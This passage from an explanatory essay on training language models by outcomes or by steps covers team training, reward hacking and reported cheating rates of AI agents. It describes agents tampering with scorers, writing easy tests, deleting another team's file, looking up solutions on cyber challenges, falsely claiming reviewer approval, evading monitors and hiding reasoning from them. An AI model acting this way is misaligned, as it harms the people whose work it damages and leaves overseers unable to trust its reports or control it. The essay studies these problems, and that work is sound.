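With η at 0.85, the same formula gives about 17,000 wafers for an effect 50 steps back and about 57 million for one 100 steps back. A single check halfway through a 100-stage process reduces the requirement to about 17,000.

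Language-model developers often run many attempts from the same starting point and compare the results. Emadi shows that this helps only a little, because the attempts resemble each other. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth no more than ten independent ones. When η is 0.85, ten times as much data extends the limit by only about 14 steps.

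The two results are compatible because they assume different things about coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee is useful when C stays moderate, and Emadi notes that C grows exponentially with the number of steps in the blurred case. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar division for systems that gather their own data. Results alone are enough when a moderate set of situations and actions covers everything the policies might do. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem where the number of trials needed to learn from results alone grows exponentially with the number of quantities that determine the reward. With a score for each step, the number of trials grows only with the square of that number, because step scores let the learner exploit the simple form of the reward, which a total can hide.

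Neither theory settles how far outcome-based training can take language models. These models start from human text, so they already make many sensible choices and sometimes succeed. Fading information about earlier steps also matters less if it fades because later steps repair earlier mistakes, since those mistakes then have little effect on the result. However, some steps do harm that the result doesn't measure. If an agent deletes another team's file while completing its task, the task score won't reflect the deletion, however many runs the developers collect.

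Step scores are also flawed, because they can overrate long arguments. Emadi points out that a 100-step argument with 99% of its steps correct on average has only a 37% chance of being correct throughout, if errors are independent. A reward that adds up correct steps would give that argument an average score of 99 out of 100.

Scoring each step also doesn't make training process-based in Ought's sense, because developers can derive step scores from results, as Jia and colleagues show. For example, if attempts to finish a solution succeed 40% of the time before a step and 70% after it, the step earns 0.3. Such scores can speed up learning, but MONA excludes them because a step that tampers with the final test would also earn a high score.

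### Teams of language models

Developers have begun to train language models in teams, which raises the same credit assignment problem as training traffic lights. *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains two models on a joint reward. In its programming tasks, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, which may call the helper. The team makes several attempts at each task, and both models learn from how far each attempt's score is above or below the average. In *MAPoRL* (2025), several models discuss a problem, and a verifier scores both the discussion and the answers. Its experiments suggest that training the models separately isn't enough to make them collaborate well.

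Subtracting the average corrects for a task's difficulty but not for a teammate's contribution. If the helper function is useless and the main function ignores it, the program may still pass, and both models get the credit. This is easier to correct in software than in a city, because developers can run the same program again without the helper. If it passes 60% of its tests with the helper and 50% without, the helper's difference reward is 10 percentage points.

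A shared reward is a poor choice for a model whose job is to check the others. Suppose one model writes tests, another writes code, and both are rewarded according to the share of tests the code passes. The first model can then increase its reward by writing easy tests. In MONA's programming experiment, a single model that wrote both the tests and the code cheated in the same way. It would be better to reward the tester for finding real faults, even though the two models' rewards would then conflict.

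Cheating may also spread within a team. Newsroom America reports Harvard-affiliated research in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Newsroom America is an automated newsroom, so the exact figures need confirming, but a gap that large would matter a great deal for teams that share their work.

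### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

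The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
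| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The range suggests that a developer's choices matter a lot, and that training on task success doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But even an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Cheating rates are much higher on some harder tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The other 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating,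 and four cheated more under some of the instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Evidence from everyday use is less dramatic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitors in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their changes. These figures are probably the most useful for estimating current harm, since nobody designed the sessions to provoke misbehavior.

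### Will better tests and monitoring be enough?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. Farquhar and colleagues credit him with the worry that AI systems will learn to seem good in evaluations without being good. Anthropic research from August 2026 gives this worry some support. According to InternetUA, the research found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

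Others put more hope in ordinary improvements. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, urges evaluators to search the records of test runs for cheating and use what they find to improve their benchmarks. One reader of Byrnes's post suspects that developers will have to solve most reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes agrees about the near term, arguing that if a model can learn that correct answers are good, it can learn that flagrant lying is bad, since developers can detect both. Another reader replies that such fixes will work in every case people test but eventually fail in one that nobody tested.

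Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit the optimists' prediction so far. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that the models only learned to behave on those tests. However, auditors can count only the cheating they recognise, and Christiano and Byrnes worry about systems that could hide it.

Training against a monitor can also make cheating harder to find. In the loan experiment, the monitor checked for mentions of nationality, and ordinary training produced notes that concealed it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors out of the reward and using them only to decide whether a model is fit to release. But if they retrain every model that fails until one passes, they are selecting for models that pass, some of which may have learned to evade the monitors.
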